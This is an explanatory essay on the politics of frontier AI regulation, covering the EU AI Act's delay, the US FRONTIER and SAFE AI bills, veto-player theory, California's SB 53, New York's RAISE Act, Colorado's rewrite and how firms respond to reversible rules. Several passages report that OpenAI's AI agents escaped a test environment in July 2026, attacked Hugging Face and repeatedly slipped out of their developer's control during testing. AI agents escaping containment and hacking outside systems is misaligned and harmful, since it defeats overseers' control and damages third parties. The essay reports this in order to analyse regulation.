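The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had heard of large language models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models, and France, Germany and Italy resisted binding ones until late in the talks. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models, including the most powerful, applied on schedule from August 2, 2025. The duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due a year later. But the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and some member states had not yet named an enforcement authority. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU's legislators deferred the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems to December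 2, 2027. The delay mainly affected ordinary uses of AI and did not apply to the rules for frontier models.

### The bills before Congress

On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that these companies would undergo outside audits and report safety incidents to federal and state regulators.

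The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, wanted AI legislation to come from the Energy and Commerce Committee rather than from Obernolte, the Miami Herald reported.

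After seven weeks of comments, the two sponsors reworked part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with five cosponsors (H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI saw some flaws but called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" (quoted by Capitol Releases). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it. Placement in the upper two tiers depends on revenue and on AI development spending over 36 months.

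| Tier | Who is in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; register; pass an independent audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
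| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed outside body to assess risk controls continuously, with access to unredacted records |

The bill uses the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order, 10²⁶ operations, but unlike that order it would let the government stop a model. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. It is unclear whether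 that clause would have prevented the June letter to Anthropic, because the Commerce Department relied on export controls.

A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write each of three sets of detailed rules, far less than agencies usually take. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the June draft had authorised $100 million a year for the US testing centre and special pay for technical experts. The July bill does little more than define the under secretary's post.

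In August the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act. After the Hugging Face attack, he also wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Neither chamber has passed either version.

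In the Senate, John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar instead discussed a "duty of care", which would oblige developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. The government could also block the release of some models, subject to challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

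The Senate talks stalled quickly. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. Nineteen days later, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He had already cancelled a committee vote before the summer recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

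Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the newest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could go further than the federal rules. The sponsors are still consulting on the bill's text.

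The House and Senate plans would all make the largest developers show what they are doing about catastrophic risk, and most would let the government stop a model. The dispute over state laws has delayed these plans more than their differences have. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by the government, with states free to add their own. In late November, the technology trade group CCIA was still arguing for a single national rulebook (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A narrower bill, which would give the US testing centre a basis in law, got further, and the House Science Committee approved it in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

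### A new Congress in January

The elections of November 3, 2026 filled every seat in the House and about a third of the Senate. Bernie Sanders, who wants Congress to ban superintelligence, said that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country" (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027, and any bill the old one has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but committees have to start again. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed a bipartisan bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*), and it lapsed within weeks when that Congress ended.

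Control of each chamber matters because the majority party picks the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a vote. House Democrats had prepared for a majority, and one told reporters that they would have a framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year", according to the Miami Herald. But a House majority isn't enough to pass a law, because neither party has the 60 senators usually needed to end debate, and Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. A frontier AI law in the next two years will therefore need support from both parties, and almost certainly from Trump.

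### Veto players on a line

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general explanation for this kind of deadlock in a 1995 article and in his book *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Some are institutions, such as the US Senate, and others are parties in a governing coalition. Each accepts a proposal only if it prefers the proposal to the current policy. The current policy therefore stays in place until all of them accept the same alternative.

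AI policy can be placed on a scale from 0, where developers have no duties, to 10, where every frontier model needs a government licence. Suppose three veto players, each able to block any change, have positions at 2, 5 and 8 and want policy as close to their own position as possible. If policy is now at 4, the player at 2 will block any move up and the other two will block any move down. At every point between 2 and 8, at least one player will block a move up and at least one will block a move down, so no policy in that range can change.

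If there is no regulation yet, policy is at 0 and all three players want more. The player at 2 will accept any law below 4, because 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is. The others would accept much more, but they need its agreement, so the first law falls between 0 and 4, depending on who proposes it. More generally, if the least demanding veto player is at *m*, the first law has to fall below 2*m*. When *m* is 0, no law can pass, however much everyone else wants one.

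When one party governs alone, no range of policies is protected from change. A party at 2 sets policy at 2, and if a party at 8 wins the next election, policy moves to 8.

The player at 5 changes none of these results, because anything that satisfies the players at 2 and 8 also satisfies it. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Counting veto players can therefore mislead, and the distance between the two furthest apart matters more. When the two chambers of Congress and the president all want the same thing, they can pass a law in days.

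When there are many veto players with distant views, laws pass late but last, while a single veto player can pass a law early that its successor easily undoes. However, a law is safe only while there are veto players on both sides of it. Suppose an election leaves the veto players at 0, 1 and 3, with a law at 4. All three now want less regulation, so they can weaken the law. They cannot abolish it, because the player at 3 would rather keep it unchanged than see it fall below 2, whereas a single party at 0 would abolish it.

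Weak laws are protected from change just as strong ones are. The players at 2, 5 and 8 could replace an absence of rules with a law just under 4, but if they first pass a mild law at 2, the player at 2 has exactly what it wants and will block anything stronger. Some safety advocates worried about this with a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could forestall better rules later.

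Tsebelis tested the first half of the trade-off in 1999, using laws on working time and working conditions in 15 Western European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties stood further apart passed fewer significant laws, as the theory predicts. Whether laws that are hard to pass last longer is more difficult to test, because a bill that many veto players accept must already have had broad support. It might have lasted just as long in a country with only one veto player.

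### Telephone companies and credible promises

Countries with few veto players have other ways to make their promises believable. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telecoms regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994). A telephone company spends heavily on cables it cannot move, and a government can then win votes by forcing down its prices. Companies that expect this will not invest, which is another case of time inconsistency.

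Levy and Spiller found that several kinds of regulation could attract investment if three restraints were all present: limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changing the rules, and courts or similar bodies able to enforce both. In Jamaica, the regulator held prices down, investment suffered, and the state took over the telephone company in 1975. When Jamaica privatised the company again in the late 1980s, the licence promised its owners a return of 17.5 to 20 per cent, and investment recovered. Britain also relied on a licence, because any new majority in Parliament could rewrite a statute. The regulator could amend British Telecom's licence only with the company's consent or after an inquiry by the competition authority.

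A British government could copy this by signing contracts with AI developers that give its institute access to their models for a fixed number of years. The comparison has a serious weakness, because the telecoms promise protected a company that would go to court if the government broke it. A safety rule protects the public from a government that gives in to companies, and a developer may be glad if ministers stop enforcing its testing contract, so someone else would need the right to sue. The evidence also comes from only five countries, in an industry where equipment lasted for decades.

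### Four political systems

The United States fits the prediction of late laws well, as it has no frontier AI statute. This means no one can test how long such a law would last there, but health care offers a comparison. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and had promised for seven years to repeal Barack Obama's Affordable Care Act. A narrow repeal bill failed in the Senate by one vote. Later that year Republicans cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. The law survived but lost an important part, much as in the example with players at 0, 1 and 3.

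Britain is the hardest case for the theory to explain. Labour had a majority of more than 150 in the Commons and could have passed its short AI bill within a year. It held back because it had doubts of its own and worried about how a foreign government and companies would react, though neither has a formal vote in Parliament. The Online Safety Act, on harmful internet content, took four and a half years from the first policy paper to become law in October 2023, with the Conservatives in power throughout. A government that faces few veto players can legislate quickly but may not want to. The theory's other prediction, that such a government's laws are easy to reverse, fits Britain better. The Conservatives passed an Act in April 2024 to support their plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. Labour dropped the plan within days of taking office that July, and Parliament repealed the Act in 2025.

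The European Union took more than three years to pass the AI Act, as veto player theory predicts for a system with many veto players. Yet the same institutions deferred the high-risk duties less than two years after the Act entered into force. This is consistent with the theory, because deferral was the only change that most supporters and opponents of strict rules preferred to the law as written. Both sides could see that companies had no finished standards to follow, so they could agree on a later date, but they did not agree to remove the duties.

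China has no competitive elections and comes closest to having a single veto player, the Communist Party leadership, yet its policy towards technology companies has swung widely. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. They fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021, and that July they investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which eliminated most of the industry within months.

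As the economy slowed, China's leadership promised in April 2022 to support internet platforms, and a fine of about $1 billion on Ant in July 2023 largely ended the regulatory campaign against them. When regulators proposed limits on video game spending that December, technology shares plunged, and the proposal disappeared from the regulator's website the next month. *High Wire* (2024), by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, links these swings to the concentration of power at the top, which leads agencies to overreach when leaders signal a priority and retreat when the signal changes. Policy can therefore be volatile even without elections.

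China has made rules on AI quickly and, so far, kept them fairly steady. The internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and a softer version took effect that August, exempting systems that developers do not offer to the public. A full AI law has moved more slowly. It was in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. Even a government that faces no veto may prefer rules it can change easily.

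Canada had a minority government, and the delay to Bill C-27 fits the theory. But the bill died because the parliamentary session ended and the same party, once re-elected, did not want to revive it, rather than because a veto player voted it down.

### Discretion, crisis and the gap before a law takes effect

Veto players make the text of a law hard to change, but officials often decide what it means in practice. Congress left the Export Control Reform Act in place while successive administrations used it to open and close the Chinese market for AI chips. The FRONTIER Act could allow similar changes. According to its July summary, the new under secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but the summary lists no power to lower them. A later administration could therefore release some developers from their duties without Congress, while extending the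 duties to smaller models might take a new Act. To raise the thresholds, the administration would have to go through notice and comment, and opponents could argue in court that the new thresholds no longer covered the developers who pose catastrophic risks.

Laws passed quickly in a crisis can also last. George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress had set many of those powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made most of them permanent. On Tsebelis's account, the attacks moved every veto player in the same direction at once, and when some later moved back, the others could protect the law. An AI disaster could also produce lasting laws, whether good or bad. Legislators would be writing them in a hurry, and their successors might struggle to correct them.

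Smaller incidents have not been enough to end the delay. ARI and its allies cited the AI incidents of summer 2026 in their letter to Senate leaders, but the Senate talks stalled two weeks later. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

An expiry date reverses the protection that veto players give an existing law. If a law lapses unless Congress renews it, keeping it requires every veto player's agreement, so any one of them can end it by refusing. The three-year limit on preemption in the Great American AI Act draft would have favoured the states in this way.

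A law is also easier to change before it takes effect. Companies can see what it will cost them, but the people it would protect have no benefits to lose yet. Europe's deferral and Colorado's decision to replace its AI Act both came during that period. Legislators often delay a law's start to win over reluctant colleagues and give companies time to prepare. For a frontier AI law, a two-year delay may span several generations of models and an election.

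## Can US state laws keep safety rules alive when federal policy reverses?

California and New York have each passed a frontier AI law while Congress has argued over one. Supporters see state law as a hedge against federal policy reversals, because the fifty legislatures answer to different voters at different times and rarely change direction together. One large state can also set a rule that companies follow everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect", after the state's car-emission standards. Frontier AI suits this effect because a developer normally trains and tests one model for the whole country, so a safety test required by California also covers the model used in other states.

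Passing the same safety rule in several states protects it better if each state's risk of reversal is independent of the others. A rule with a 20 per cent risk of reversal at each election has about a 51 per cent chance of surviving three elections. If three states pass the rule and face that risk independently, the chance that at least one keeps it is 1 − 0.488³, or about 88 per cent. But a federal law that overrides state law on the same subject, known as preemption, would remove all three rules at once. If Congress has a 40 per cent chance of passing such a law over the same period, the chance that at least one state's rule survives falls to 0.6 × 0.88, or about 53 per cent, and adding more states could not raise it above 60 per cent.

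### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required safeguards before training began. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Developers above a revenue threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so a developer that breaks its published promises also breaks state law. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Act also protects employees who report dangers.

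New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments passed the state senate by 58 votes to 1, and Hochul signed them in March 2026. They brought the Act close to SB 53. They removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

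| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a risk framework; report on new models; report safety incidents | Similar, plus filing a disclosure statement with the state |
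| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours in most cases |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can update the details | Mainly the legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under New York's law, a state office can write new rules without a new Act. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them. New York's law is therefore better protected against policy drift, although a hostile governor could use the same office to weaken it.

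SB 53 restored some of the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order. It took effect a little over eleven months after Trump revoked the order, and it uses the same computing threshold. In some ways it goes further, because it requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, which Biden's order did not. But it does not require developers to report planned training runs or large computing clusters, and their confidential reports go to a state emergency office rather than to federal security agencies. Neither state can stop a release because a model looks dangerous.

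### A law that missed the first big incident

Enforcement of SB 53 has been slow to start, and no fine is publicly known. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the new law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident" it had complied. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the watchdog made a second complaint in September, about risk assessments that OpenAI had promised to publish for its Astra models, including assessments of loss of control.

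SB 53 also did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, because it defines a reportable incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack is not known to have caused any of these. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. An industry executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought the change might both improve safety and burden OpenAI's smaller rivals.

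California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws instead, suing OpenAI on November 16 under the state's general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. No court has yet tested these allegations.

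Republican officials acted too. In August, Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition told OpenAI to stop tests that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could run them safely, and suggested that the facts might support claims under state law (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). This is stronger evidence than SB 53 that states can hedge against federal reversal, because officials from both parties used powers that did not depend on an AI law. But lawsuits of this kind usually come after the harm, and a settlement binds only one company.

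### Colorado rewrites its own law

Colorado's AI Act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It would have required companies to take reasonable care when using AI to make decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they only postponed the start to June 30, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

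Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the Act on April 9, 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Enterprise DNA reported that a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement on April 27. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, before any court had decided whether the original was constitutional. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

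The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and enforcement depends on rules from the state attorney general (LawFuel). Polis and the current attorney general both leave office that month because of term limits, so their successors will decide how strictly to apply it.

Federal pressure probably hastened Colorado's rewrite of its AI Act, but it cannot be the main cause. Governor Polis already had doubts when he signed the Act, and the state first postponed it months before the federal government took any action against it. Anyone who relies on there being fifty legislatures can overlook the risk that a state will undo its own law.

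### Washington tries to stop the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, partly because budget bills can pass with a simple majority only if their provisions mainly concern spending or revenue. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years collapsed, and the Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Steve Scalise and other Republicans tried again that November through the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but negotiators left the provision out.

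Trump then acted alone. His order of December 11, 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and attacked the states' laws in several ways:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose part of their broadband funding.
- Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
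- White House advisers were to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state rules, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

The order could not cancel a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can do that. Agencies can add conditions to grants only where the law allows. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more by June 2026.

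Court results have been mixed and mostly provisional. xAI also sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, claiming, among other things, that it violates the company's right to free speech (Simpson). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued. The Colorado case ended the threat of enforcement without settling the constitutional question, and no court is known to have struck down SB 53 or the RAISE Act. States can also cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. Under that decision, a state rule is not invalid merely because companies have to change what they do elsewhere.

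Congress remains the more serious threat. The Great American AI Act draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would have suspended the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but perhaps not lawsuits like Bonta's, because a general law on unfair competition does not target AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The SAFE AI Act instead sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place.

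### The precedent of California's cars

California has regulated car emissions for more than half a century, including under presidents hostile to its rules. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but let California apply for waivers because it had severe smog and had begun regulating exhaust first. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant a waiver unless it finds one of three faults, for example that California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

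The arrangement survived direct challenges from two administrations. George W. Bush's EPA announced in December 2007 that it was refusing a waiver for greenhouse gas standards, and Obama's EPA granted it in June 2009. Trump's first administration withdrew a later waiver in September 2019, and Biden's restored it in March 2022. These decisions interrupted California's policy for about a year and a half the first time and two and a half years the second. Similar gaps would matter more in frontier AI, where the technology changes much faster.

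In 2025 Congress passed resolutions under the Congressional Review Act to cancel three of the waivers, including one for a rule that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. The Republican majority did this even though GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that the Act did not apply to waivers. Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, and California and ten other states sued the same day. If the resolutions stand, a later president who supports the waivers cannot simply restore them, because the Act also blocks close substitutes.

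Unlike California's car standards, the state's AI law, SB 53, does not need federal permission. Congress could cancel the permission for the car standards by a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act's fast-track procedure, but that act does not apply to state laws. To preempt SB 53, Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, or a provision that could pass through the budget process. However, Congress wrote California's special status on cars into the Clean Air Act, and no federal law gives any state a comparable right to regulate AI.

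### What states cannot do, and the case for one rule

States cannot match the federal government's knowledge of frontier models. The NSA's tests of models' hacking ability are classified, and California's emergency office was set up to handle disasters such as fires and earthquakes, not to evaluate AI. Bonta says even subpoenas have brought his office little more than public statements and redacted messages. States also cannot control chip exports or negotiate testing arrangements with foreign governments for the country. Their penalties are small too. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face its heaviest duties.

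State rules can conflict so that a company cannot offer the same model everywhere, for example if one state required a model to refuse certain requests and another forbade such refusals. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline do not conflict, since a company can meet both by following the shorter one. Complying with many states' rules also adds fixed costs. OpenAI argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb the cost while young companies often could not, although the $500 million threshold now spares most young companies the heaviest duties. States can reduce conflict without Congress, as New York did by following California, but doing so weakened New York's stricter bill.

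The best arguments for a uniform national rule concern democracy and capacity. Voters in Texas or Ohio have no say in California's legislature, yet a law passed there can shape the models they use. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. A federal regulator could combine intelligence, technical testing and a power to stop dangerous models, which neither state has. The FRONTIER Act would create that power, and it might then be reasonable to accept fewer state rules in return.

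That argument is much weaker for freezing state laws before the federal rules are working. An agency might need years to write regulations, and a later administration could leave them unenforced while the ban on state action continued. A federal law that set a maximum could still preserve some of the protection state laws offer against federal reversal if preemption ended automatically whenever the government failed to issue or enforce the rules. A federal minimum would preserve more of that protection, but rules would be less uniform across states. SB 53 already contains a modest version of this compromise, since California can let companies meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal standard.

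Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard has become more likely. Any preemption law would need support from both parties, so Congress is unlikely in the next two years to override SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them with federal duties. California's politics are less predictable because Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

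## How do companies behave when they expect a rule to be reversed?

Developers covered by SB 53 must decide how much to spend complying with a law that Congress could still override. Any company faces a similar choice when a rule's future is in doubt. If developers spend years waiting for a testing requirement to be repealed, it does little good even if it survives two elections.

### The value of waiting

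Economists treat the cost of compliance as an irreversible investment, meaning one that a company cannot get back. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck set out real-options theory, which likens an opportunity to invest to a financial option because the company can wait for news before deciding. Investing early gives up the chance to wait, so an irreversible investment has to do better than break even to be worth making today.

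Suppose complying with a safety rule now costs a company 10, and breaking it costs 15 if the rule survives, which happens with probability s. If the company must decide now or never, breaking the rule has an expected cost of 15s, so the company complies if 15s is more than 10, or s is more than 2/3.

Now suppose the company can wait without penalty until it knows whether the rule survives, then pay 12 to comply if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Waiting costs 12s on average, so the company complies now, at a cost of 10, only if s exceeds 10/12, or 5/6. At s = 0.8, a company forced to decide immediately would comply, but a company allowed to wait would wait, because its expected cost would be 9.6 instead of 10.

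Raising the fine for breaking the rule from 15 to 50 would not change this, because a company that can wait never pays the fine. But charging companies an extra 3 for complying late would raise the cost of waiting to 15s and bring the threshold back down to 2/3. A charge of 2 for waiting, owed even if the rule is repealed, would have the same effect, because waiting would then cost 12s + 2, which is more than 10 whenever s exceeds 2/3.

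### How resistance makes reversal more likely

A company that openly refuses to comply challenges the government to enforce the rule, and if its product is popular, officials may prefer to change the rule instead. Minimal compliance is safer for the company. For example, a developer could publish a safety framework that arguably satisfies a disclosure law but is too vague to tell readers much, and opponents could then dismiss the law as paperwork. Delay works best when many companies do it. If most of an industry is unready at the deadline, enforcement would cause widespread disruption, which gives legislators a reason to postpone the rule.

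Litigation can help a company even if it would eventually lose. Brookings' *How the Trump administration can legally delay Obama-era regulations* notes that if a rule stays in force while an agency works on repealing it, companies have to start investing in compliance. A court order suspending the rule spares them that expense, and a new administration may stop defending the rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, voted in March 2025 to stop defending its climate disclosure rule, according to Intelligize's *By Extending Compliance Deadlines, is the SEC 'Deregulating by Delay?'*. It had not repealed the rule, and 18 states could continue the defence. In Colorado, xAI's lawsuit had already paused enforcement of the AI Act when legislators replaced the law.

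Lobbying for repeal is the most direct method, and companies that have not yet paid to comply have the most to gain from it.

Because resistance weakens a rule, expectations of reversal can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the rule in the example has a 0.9 chance of surviving if most companies comply early, but only a 0.7 chance if most wait. A company that expects the others to comply will comply too, because 0.9 is above 5/6. If it expects them to wait, it will wait too, and the rule will be more likely to fall. Without the option of waiting, it would comply in both cases, since even 0.7 is above 2/3.

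### What firms have done under uncertain rules

*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2015) built an index from how often newspapers wrote about uncertain economic policy, and checked it against human readings of 12,000 articles. When the index rose, firms in sectors that depend heavily on policy, such as defence and health care, cut investment and employment. Across the US economy, a rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded a fall of about 6 per cent in gross investment. But the index also rises during wars and financial crises, which can reduce investment for other reasons, and a firm that invests less is not necessarily breaking a rule.

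A dispute over air pollution gives better evidence of the effect on compliance. In 2005 the EPA announced a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide from coal plants in the eastern United States, to start in 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the rule should not cover them, so their plants had more reason than others to doubt that they would have to comply. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, found that these plants installed fewer scrubbers, which are expensive and permanent, and relied more on pollution permits and cleaner coal than plants in the other states did. They also reduced their pollution by 13 per cent less on average. In December 2008 the court exempted Minnesota but not Florida or Texas. Plants in Florida and Texas then became more likely than others to install scrubbers, as real-options theory predicts. Dorsey first estimated that the uncertainty had added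 $252 million to compliance costs, but later roughly halved the figure.

The doubt in that case came from a lawsuit, not an election. Dorsey also cites a 2012 study by Fabrizio, which found that state requirements to use renewable energy increased investment significantly less in states that had reversed regulations before. This is closer to political reversal, although those states may differ from others in ways that also deter investors.

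Uncertainty about a rule can reduce pollution. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022) used generators' decisions to estimate what they believed about a rule on mercury and other toxic emissions. At the lowest point, generators behaved as if the rule had a 43 per cent chance of enforcement, too low for the company in the example to comply even if it could not delay the decision. Resolving the uncertainty early would have raised profits by $1.39 billion, but also the costs of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion. If plants had been unlikely to close, however, early certainty would have reduced pollution.

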